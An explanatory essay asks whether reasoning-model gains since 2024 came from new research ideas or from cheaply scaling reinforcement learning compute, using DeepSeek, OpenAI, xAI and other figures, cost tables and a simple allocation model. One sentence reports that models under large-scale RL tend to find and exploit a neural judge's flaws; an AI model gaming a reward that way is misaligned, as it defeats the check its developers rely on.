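# Reasoning-model gains since 2024: new ideas or the cheap scaling of reinforcement learning?

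## What reasoning training is, and the two explanations of its gains

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other companies had similar models within months. These models did far better than their predecessors at mathematics, science questions and programming. Their developers achieved this mainly by adding a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is trained using rewards for success. At first, this stage used very little computing power compared with the rest of training.

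People who study AI progress explain the gains from reasoning training in two ways. Researchers may have found an unusually good idea, or they may have started scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, when the first gains take little spending. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts of what happens once AI systems do AI research, because those forecasts depend partly on how much progress research has produced so far.

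### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the text more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published an unusually full account of its methods, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but, without further training, mostly continues whatever text it is given.

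For years, developers had followed pretraining with smaller stages, such as training the model to imitate good example answers and using RL with a reward that approximates human raters' preferences. RL on language models was therefore already established by 2024, and the new part was using it at length on problems whose answers a program can check.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to the V3 base model. One problem in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. When a = 3, this gives x = 1, which satisfies the equation. A training step on such a problem goes as follows.

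1. The model writes 16 separate solutions. Its choice of each token is partly random, so the solutions differ. In the attempt that the paper prints, the model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts over.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward if they match. A second reward goes to attempts that keep the working and the answer in their proper places. Neither reward depends on whether the working is any good.
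3. The algorithm scores each attempt against the others in its group. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and leave the format reward aside. The average reward is then 0.25, and after division by the spread of the rewards each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. The parameters shift so that the tokens in the right attempts become more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Built-in limits keep any single shift small.

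If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, none is better or worse than the average, so the problem provides no signal about correctness. Training therefore depends heavily on having enough problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each covering 512 attempts across 32 problems. Over that run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer working led to right answers more often, so the updates favoured it.

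The method needs a reliable way to check answers. Math problems with definite answers and code that must pass a set of tests have one, but essays don't. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge for reasoning problems, because in large-scale RL the model tends to find and exploit the judge's flaws. R1, the model DeepSeek went on to release, had more stages of training than R1-Zero. It was first trained on several thousand example conversations, and later had further imitation training and a second round of RL. In practice, then, "reasoning training" combines RL with imitation training, and RL is the main part.

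The working that the model writes is its chain of thought. Users could already get older models to produce one by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". This helped, but models like the original GPT-4 gained less and less from being told to think for longer, as Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI explained in an early primer on reasoning models. After reasoning training, a model can use thousands of tokens on a hard question and do better as a result. RL therefore improved performance both by making the model reason better over a given length and by letting it make use of much greater lengths.

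### Compute and software progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴, operations. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers, so the developer pays for it with every question but pays for training only once. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token reply from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations and a 10,000-token reply takes ten times that.

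In an essay, Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, and gives the first reasoning models as an example. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the training compute, software efficiency has doubled.

Measured software efficiency can rise even when researchers have no new ideas. In an invented example, a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on RL, and the resulting model is as good as one that would have needed 1,000 units of pretraining alone. Measured efficiency is then about ten times higher, since 101 units achieved what would have taken 1,000. The next year, the developer uses the same method but raises RL to 10 units, and the model is as good as one that would have needed 2,000 units of pretraining alone. The total is now 110 units,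 so the factor is about 18. Measured efficiency has nearly doubled because the developer scaled up an existing method, and total compute hardly changed because RL was such a small part of it.

### Why o1 counted as a break

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, previously the company's leading general model. With one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% (the figure in the announcement's table; its text gives 12%) and o1 solved 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%, which was higher than the score of the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 better than 89%.

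OpenAI has since marked o1 as deprecated, and later models have far surpassed it, but these numbers were startling at the time. A jump of that size had usually come with a new and much more expensive pretraining run, and o1 did not appear to have had one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter review from the weeks after the launch, put o1 well ahead of every other language model on the market and credited RL.

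OpenAI ran o1 at its highest thinking setting for most of these tests, so the gap reflects extra inference compute as well as a better-trained model. In blind comparisons, people preferred answers from o1-preview, an early version, by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary writing tasks. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check, as one would expect from the way the training works.

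Even so, the approach spread quickly. By the time Transformer published *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, all the major general-purpose models had been trained with RL for reasoning.

### A productive idea, or a neglected input

The first explanation is that o1 and its successors came from a research breakthrough. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that o1 improved because of a major algorithmic innovation rather than a lot more training compute, and that on these benchmarks the innovation was plausibly larger than the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Earlier research gives this some support. RL had produced superhuman play at Go years before, but as Barnett noted, it was unclear whether the same approach would carry over to language and mathematics. Researchers had also tried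 to improve language models' reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations and was central to the Go programs, but got only modest results. If it had been obvious that simply rewarding right answers would work so well, somebody would presumably have done it at scale before 2024.

The second explanation is that most of the gain came from catch-up scaling, in which developers raised spending on an input that had been far below its best share of the budget. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued this in early 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that every company was still spending little on the RL stage and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He thought this was also why several companies could produce good reasoning models at about the same time, provided they started from a strong base model. He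 found R1 much less interesting as engineering than V3, the model it was built on.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, and he wrote his essay to show that DeepSeek's success did not undermine American export controls on chips, so he had some reason to play R1 down. But he also knew what Anthropic was spending on RL, which few people outside the big developers did. The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar view later in 2025 from published charts. He argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL turns compute into capability very inefficiently, and that it has been worthwhile only because it started from such a small base.

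The arithmetic behind this view is simple. Performance tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute grows tenfold, at least over the middle of the range. While RL is 0.1% of the budget, a tenfold increase adds less than 1% to the total bill. Once RL is half the budget, the same tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. The early steps are nearly free and the later ones are not, even if each of them improves the model equally. (How much compute RL really received is the subject of the next section.)

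DeepSeek's account can support either side. DeepSeek concludes that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for RL unlock reasoning. That list includes no new algorithm, and the one DeepSeek used was a simplified version of a method from 2017, which favours catch-up scaling. But learning that these three things are enough was itself a discovery, and OpenAI had already announced that it had worked by the time DeepSeek's paper showed it could be done.

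The two explanations can both be true, and most of the people quoted here hold some mixture of them. Barnett called the success of RL a critical discovery and, in the same article, said the most remarkable thing was how little compute it had taken. A new idea can also be what makes more compute useful. Until someone had a recipe (the algorithm, reward, tasks and settings together) that made RL on language models work, using ten times more compute for it would have improved the models little, but afterward it improved them a lot.

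This makes the credit hard to divide even in principle. If the recipe and the compute each achieve little without the other, the gain comes from combining them. A third factor is the quality of the base model. Epoch AI's essay on software progress suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, so part of what looks like a new idea in 2024 may be an old idea that began to work once base models were good enough.

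We can still ask a narrower and more useful question, which is how much models improved when RL compute rose and the recipe stayed the same, and how much they improved when the recipe changed and compute did not. If the first effect is larger, the pace of progress in 2024 and 2025 depended on a spending gap that closes as labs spend more on RL. If the second is larger, the pace depended on researchers' work, and more research might sustain it.

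### Returns to research

Forecasters have a particular reason to want this settled, which concerns the returns to research, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the total research on language models doubles and a developer then needs half the training compute for the same result, r is 1. If the developer needs only a quarter, efficiency has doubled twice and r is 2.

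If AI systems take over the research, better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which then improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. The value of r determines which effect is stronger. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls a fizzle. This assumes that nothing else runs short. Chips for experiments could well run short, and then progress may not accelerate even with r above 1.

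Nobody can observe r directly. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate it by comparing the historical growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. They acknowledge that they measure both poorly, and their estimates fall on both sides of 1. They assume that software progress ran at a constant rate, but note that the rise of reasoning models might have marked an acceleration.

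If new ideas produced that acceleration, research has been more productive than the older figures imply, and the estimate of r should go up. If the acceleration came mostly from scaling up RL, a neglected part of the compute budget, then crediting it to research makes r look too high. A workforce of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not scale up RL compute from almost nothing a second time. It might find another neglected input, though, and finding one would count as research.

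## How much compute reinforcement learning received, and what each increase cost

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that RL spending was "small for all players" but that companies were rushing to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He gave no figure for any company's spending at the time, but judging by the numbers several developers have since published, he seems to have been right about early 2025. By the end of that year, some developers had moved well beyond a small share.

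The figures below give RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute. At 100%, or parity, RL makes up half of the two stages' combined compute.

### RL compute, model by model

| Date | Model and developer | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | about 20% | Outside estimate, now doubtful |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek), including R1-Zero | about 5.5% of GPU-hours | Calculation from hours DeepSeek disclosed later |
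| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Estimate from disclosed GPU-hours |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Estimate from disclosed training steps |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | unknown, but ten times o1's | Disclosed on a chart |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Outside reading of a launch chart |
| September 2025 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking (Meituan) | nearly 20% | Disclosed |
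| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | over 10% | Disclosed |
| October 2026 | A reasoning model for Indian languages | about 2% of GPU-hours | Calculation from disclosed hours, continued pretraining only |

The two figures for R1 differ by a factor of almost four. The higher one comes from Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who estimated within months of the model's release that its RL took about 6 × 10²³ operations, which meant generating about 2 trillion tokens at a cost of about $1 million. Epoch AI used his compute estimate as a baseline for o1, which had similar benchmark scores, but warned that the estimate was very uncertain.

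DeepSeek published its own figures later in 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* in Nature. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Creating the data for imitation training took another 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. The base model cost roughly $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That implies nearly 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, so all the work on R1 took about 5.5% as much compute as pretraining.

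DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 hours is very hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate. An H800 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 147,000 hours would yield about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is less than Erdil's figure, and chips doing RL run far below their peak. Arithmetic at 8-bit precision would roughly double the maximum but still leave a wide gap. The estimate of 2 trillion tokens doesn't fit either, because R1-Zero's run comprised about 5.3 million attempts, which would have to average more than 370,000 tokens each. DeepSeek capped R1's answers at 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests.

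The 20% figure is therefore almost certainly too high, and R1 no longer looks like an exception to Amodei's statement. DeepSeek's $294,000 also falls within the range he gave as an example, in which spending rises from $0.1 million to $1 million. Epoch AI could not tell whether he had a real model in mind.

The estimate for Phi-4-reasoning is easy to reproduce. Microsoft reported 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI read a typical attempt length of 10,000 tokens off a graph, which gives about 460 million tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even if the typical attempt were twice as long, the total would be under 0.01% of pretraining compute.

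Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL stage took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, almost as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero together. Yet its ratio of RL to pretraining compute is under 1%, because Nvidia started from a Meta base model pretrained with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. So a low ratio can simply mean that the base model took a lot of compute to pretrain.

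OpenAI has disclosed a relative increase in training compute from o1 to o3, but no absolute amount. In the livestream that introduced o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the axis measured, but Epoch AI concluded that it was most likely RL compute alone. An early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little training in total could not have scored that high. Khatri and colleagues also take the increase in RL compute to be more than tenfold. o1 and o3 were released only four months apart.

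No one outside OpenAI knows where that tenfold increase started. For the sake of the arithmetic, Ord supposes that RL compute rose from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%. If o1 had instead been at 5%, close to R1's share, o3 would already have been at 50%. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI could still have made another tenfold increase fairly cheaply if o1 had started at 1%, but not if it had started at 5%.

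xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have reached parity first. Its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange, and Ord took it to suggest that the two had become equal. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3, so Grok 3 may have been somewhere near 10%. A chart from a product launch is much weaker evidence than a table of GPU-hours, though, and "apparent parity" is about as much as it supports. As of October 2025, Ord did not think that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite got there, though he thought they were probably not far off.

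The ratio can also rise because pretraining shrinks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI did not have enough chips for a much larger pretraining run alongside its other work, and reasoning training offered similar improvements for a tiny fraction of the cost. By that autumn, according to the article, the cost of effective post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) was becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

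Two Chinese developers have published figures in between. Meituan reported in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) that its RL investment was nearly 20% of pretraining compute. It credited a new system that runs RL on tens of thousands of chips and trains more than three times as fast as methods that make every chip wait for the slowest attempt. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its RL budget had passed 10% of the cost of pretraining. Performance improved steadily as DeepSeek extended this budget, and it expected more spending to help further. It also named too little post-training compute as one of three main weaknesses of open models, which anyone can download.

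DeepSeek took most of a year to go from about 5% to more than 10%. Unless the true figure was far above 10%, that was much slower than OpenAI's tenfold increase in four months.

The spread widened in 2026. The software company Cursor reported using more compute to post-train its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. At the low end, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the released model's RL run, about 2% of the roughly 35,000 used for continued pretraining (training an existing model on further text). The share would be smaller if the original pretraining were included.

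Reinforcement learning usually received a tiny share of compute in the first reasoning models with published figures, but since mid-2025 some developers have given it a larger share. Developers that still give it a tiny share have often built on another developer's reasoning model. In those cases, the share is a poor indicator of how much RL the resulting model depends on.

### What the ratios leave out

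GPU-hours and operations give different ratios for the same model. During RL, chips spend much of their time generating attempts one token at a time, which uses less of their arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that follows European Union guidelines for counting training compute, estimates that its developers' chips ran at 85% utilisation in continued pretraining and at about 35% and 56% in two stages of RL, with wide margins of error for the RL figures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a stricter measure. They assume chips achieve 15% to 35% of their theoretical peak in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL, and their appendix uses an even lower range for RL.

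If R1's chips ran at a third of the rate DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, 5.5% of the GPU-hours would be only about 2% of the operations. GPU-hours are the better unit for what RL cost, since developers pay for chips by the hour, but operations are better for comparing RL with pretraining on a scaling curve.

Thomson's developers reserved 32 additional chips throughout each RL stage to run the language model that scored the attempts. They counted these chips separately, but an estimate based on the trained model's parameters and tokens, like the one for Phi-4-reasoning, would not include the compute used by a scoring model.

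A bigger omission is supervised fine-tuning, the imitation training that usually comes before RL. For the Indian-language model, fine-tuning took about 17,200 GPU-hours, more than twenty times as many as RL. RL alone took about 2% as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining, while RL and fine-tuning together took about 51%. The amount of compute this developer used for reasoning training could therefore be trivial or large, depending on how much of the fine-tuning we count. Epoch AI had the same difficulty and concluded, without much confidence, that RL was probably the main driver of progress at the frontier.

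The examples for fine-tuning often come from another company's reasoning model. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on data from R1. The ratios in the table leave out the RL used to train o3-mini and R1, which made those examples possible. Phi-4-reasoning does well on benchmarks with almost no RL of its own, but this doesn't show that a developer starting from nothing could get the same result with 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

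Developers also use this technique within a single company. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each of six domains, such as mathematics and programming, each with large-scale RL. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through more RL. DeepSeek applies the 10% figure to all of post-training in one place and to RL in another, so it is unclear which of these runs the figure covers.

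RL compute is even harder to count for DeepSeek's next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again describes training specialist models with RL, but on-policy distillation replaces the final RL stage. The final model generates its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to each possible next token in them. Like RL, this involves generating many attempts, but it doesn't reward right answers. A count of RL compute could include only the specialists' RL, or the distillation as well.

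Pretraining compute has grown too. DeepSeek pretrained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active per token, which took about 10²⁵ operations. That is about three times as much as V3 took, so DeepSeek would have had to roughly triple its RL compute to keep the ratio of RL to pretraining compute constant.

### Experiments and final runs

All of these figures describe runs that led to a released model, but developers spend most of their research compute on other work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and unreleased models.

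Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The totals come from company documents, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each model, the probable utilisation of the chips and their rental price. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run cost, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Even with errors of this size, final runs were probably a minority of the spending at all three companies.

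Reports on individual models also leave out compute used for experiments. DeepSeek tried its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters before it trained R1-Zero, and the $294,000 does not include that work. The GPU-hours for the Indian-language model exclude tests, retries, discarded runs and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes). Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales, including 100,000 for their largest run.

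The ratios above show that RL was a small part of final training runs, but not that it was a small part of research. The difference matters for deciding whether the gains came from new ideas or catch-up scaling. A company that spent three years and a great deal of compute learning how to do RL on language models would not have neglected RL, even if the RL run for its first reasoning model used only 1% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, but how much compute its experiments used is unknown.

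A company that follows can skip much of that work. It can read published methods, train on a leading model's output, or learn from an announcement that something is possible. It should therefore use a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies. Still, if the idea is right, R1's low cost is a poor guide to what the field spent developing reasoning models.

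### The price of each tenfold increase

In the table below, the cost of pretraining is 1 and the RL run grows tenfold with each row. The last column assumes, for illustration, that pretraining costs $100 million.

| RL relative to pretraining | Total | Total compared with the row above | Extra spending for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | $9 million |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | $90 million |
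| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | $900 million |

The next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total compute by 9.2, and each one after that would multiply it by nearly ten. In general, if RL compute is a fraction ρ of pretraining compute, raising it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10ρ)/(1 + ρ). For Meituan, whose RL compute was nearly 20% of pretraining compute, the factor is about 2.5.

Ord points out that the early increases also avoided higher costs per answer. He estimates that the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 reason for three times as long. If that increase took RL from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, OpenAI paid about 9% more for training, once, instead of tripling the cost of every answer. He also estimates that AI companies had raised RL compute about a millionfold by October 2025, which had at most doubled the total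 cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by something like a million.

These steps also take longer once RL is no longer small. While RL is 1% of pretraining, a developer can raise it tenfold in a few months by diverting a modest number of chips. After parity there is little left to divert, so RL can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole. Epoch AI put that growth at around four times a year. At this rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3. (Whether progress has in fact slowed since then is a separate question.)

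The table covers only the final run, and RL adds proportionally less to a company's whole research budget. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute, of which about $500 million went to final runs. Suppose for simplicity that those runs were all pretraining. Raising RL to the same level as pretraining would then add $500 million, which doubles the cost of final runs but raises the research budget by only 10%. Going from there to ten times pretraining would add another $4.5 billion and multiply the research budget by 1.8, compared with 5.5 for the final run in the table. Because final runs are about a tenth of the budget, RL stays cheap for one more tenfold increase than the table suggests.

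But this assumes that spending on experiments stays flat while the RL run grows, and it may well rise too. Developers have to test which problems, rewards and settings still work at a larger scale, and those tests are themselves RL runs. Khatri and colleagues needed runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours each to compare design choices for an 8-billion-parameter model. If experiments grow in proportion to final RL runs, most of the extra room disappears. Developers also need enough suitable problems to train on, not only more chips.

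### A simple model of the best share

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much a developer could gain by correcting a neglected share. Let P be pretraining compute and R be RL compute, and suppose that

effective compute = A × P^(1−σ) × R^σ

Effective compute measures how capable the finished model is, on a scale where doubling both P and R doubles it. A is the quality of the methods, which better algorithms or data improve. The exponent σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much RL matters. If σ is 0.2, 1% more RL compute raises effective compute by about 0.2%, and 1% more pretraining compute raises it by about 0.8%.

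If the total compute budget is fixed at T and a share s goes to RL, then R = sT and P = (1 − s)T, so effective compute is A × T × (1 − s)^(1−σ) × s^σ. At the best share, moving a little compute from one stage to the other doesn't change effective compute, so σ/s = (1 − σ)/(1 − s), which gives s = σ. With σ = 0.2, the best split puts 20% of the total into RL, a quarter of the amount that goes to pretraining.

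The next table shows what happens with σ = 0.2 when the total budget and A both stay the same.

| RL share of the total | Effective compute, relative to a 0.1% share |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

Raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 0.1% to 20% makes effective compute about 2.4 times as large, without better algorithms or more chips. Nearly all of this gain comes before the share reaches 10%, and effective compute changes little near its peak, so a developer at 10% has little left to gain by rebalancing. A developer that goes past the peak and uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining loses about a sixth of its effective compute.

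The gain also happens only once. When s equals σ, effective compute is a constant times A × T, so it grows only if the methods improve or the total budget grows. Suppose the budget quadruples in each of two years, and the developer raises RL's share of it from 0.1% to 20% during the first. RL compute grows 800-fold in the first year and fourfold in the second, while effective compute grows about 9.7-fold and then fourfold. Someone who divides out budget growth and attributes the rest to software progress would find a 2.4-fold gain in the first year and none in the second, even though A stayed the same throughout.

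The size of the gain depends heavily on σ, and 0.2 is only an assumption. Going from a 0.1% share to the best share would multiply effective compute by only 1.4 if σ were 0.1, by 4.3 if it were 0.3, and by almost 16 if it were 0.5. If we assume that developers choose their shares well, we can roughly infer σ from those choices, but Meituan's would suggest a value near 0.17 and xAI's would suggest 0.5.

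The formula is also inaccurate at very small RL shares. With no RL, it gives an effective compute of zero, although base models were already useful without reasoning training. It therefore probably underestimates effective compute at a 0.1% share and overestimates the gain from raising that share.

A chess experiment suggests that the best share of compute to give RL may not be constant. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written out as chess moves, and then applied RL to puzzles with a single correct solution. They started RL from many points in pretraining to find the best split for a given compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, the model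 was too weak for RL to make up for the lost pretraining. The best share also rises with the budget in their fitted scaling law, which lets model size vary.

The best share of compute for RL also depended on the goal. These results are for solving a puzzle on the first try. When Shen and colleagues gave the models 16 tries and counted a puzzle as solved if any try succeeded, RL helped the larger models little, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

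Chess models of this size are a long way from o1, but if large language models behave similarly, the small share of compute that RL received before 2024 may have been partly justified. The best share may have been small while base models were weak, then risen as pretraining improved them. In that case, the gap between the actual and best shares, which developers closed in 2024 and 2025, had partly opened only recently. The gain from closing it would also not be strictly one-off, because the best share would keep rising. Keeping up with it would probably add little in any one year, since performance changes so little near the best share.

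The formula assumes that the developer already has a working recipe. Both A and σ depend on that recipe, and a better one could raise either. Grok 4 may show how much this matters. Transformer reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its apparent parity and what was then the largest amount of pretraining data of any model. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had made, which would mean a lower A in the formula. xAI may also have gone past the best share, and we can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right.

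Before there was a working recipe, σ for reasoning may have been close to zero, though how close depends on whether anyone could have made RL work on earlier language models. If σ was zero, the best share of compute to give RL was also zero, and a developer that moved a fifth of its compute from pretraining to RL would have made its model worse. Once a recipe raises σ to 0.2, the same move multiplies effective compute by 2.4, and that whole factor counts in the calculation as a gain from reallocating compute.

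## How large the gain was, and how much came from longer thinking

The model above uses assumed numbers to show how much a neglected input could add. Measuring the actual gain from reasoning training requires comparing real models. In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1. They attributed about half of that gain to training and half to the extra time the model spends thinking. Ord analyzed some of the same data and attributed most of the gain to thinking time.

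### From a score to an amount of compute

Ho and Berg used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement. They calculated it in four steps.

1. They collected the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to these points. The curve gives an expected score for any amount of pretraining compute.
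3. They took the reasoning model's score and found where the curve reaches it. The compute at that point is what an ordinary model of the family would have needed.
4. They divided this by the training compute of the model without reasoning training.

For o1 at its high reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, with GPT-4o as the starting model, the result was about 9.

The algebra is short if the curve runs from 0% to 100% in the simplest way. Let L be the log-odds of a right answer, ln(score/(1 − score)), and let b be the amount by which L rises when pretraining compute grows tenfold. If the starting model lies on the curve, then

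gain = 10^((L of reasoning model − L of starting model)/b)

Ho and Berg used Epoch AI's own measurements, but OpenAI's published scores can illustrate the calculation. GPT-4o scored 50.6% (log-odds of 0.02) and o1 scored 77.3% (log-odds of 1.23), a difference of 1.20 in log-odds. With b = 1.26, the gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^0.95, or about 9. On the same curve, ten times the pretraining compute would have raised GPT-4o's score to about 78%, just above o1's.

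The result depends heavily on b, the slope. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a similar relationship to 809 models and found that tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With that slope, the same two GPQA scores would give a gain of 33, while a slope of 2 would give 4. MMLU-Pro is a different test, so 33 is not an alternative estimate for o1, but a modest error in the slope would change the result more than rounding it to one digit would.

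The method also becomes less stable as scores approach 100%. With b = 1.26, going from 50% to 55% is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.4, and from 90% to 95% by almost four. A few lucky answers from a strong model can therefore change the estimate a lot.

The larger model in this comparison is hypothetical, and for big gains nobody could build it. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and lists reasoning training among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That seems too strong for a single benchmark, where we can check whether two models score the same. But a much larger GPT-4o with the same GPQA score as o1 would probably have reached it through broader knowledge, and would have had different strengths elsewhere. The estimated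 gain therefore applies only to the test used to measure it.

### Other models and other tests

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 (high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for the AIME). They could use few other companies' models, because there were too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

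Ho and Berg also compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic described 3.7, with its "extended thinking" mode switched off, as an upgraded version of 3.5, and Ho and Berg took this to mean that 3.7 was 3.5 plus some reasoning training. The gains were broadly similar to those for OpenAI's models, between 1 and 100 times and centred on about 10.

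The gains vary within that range with no obvious pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Mock AIME and MATH Level 5 both test competition mathematics, but OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME and Claude gained more on MATH Level 5.

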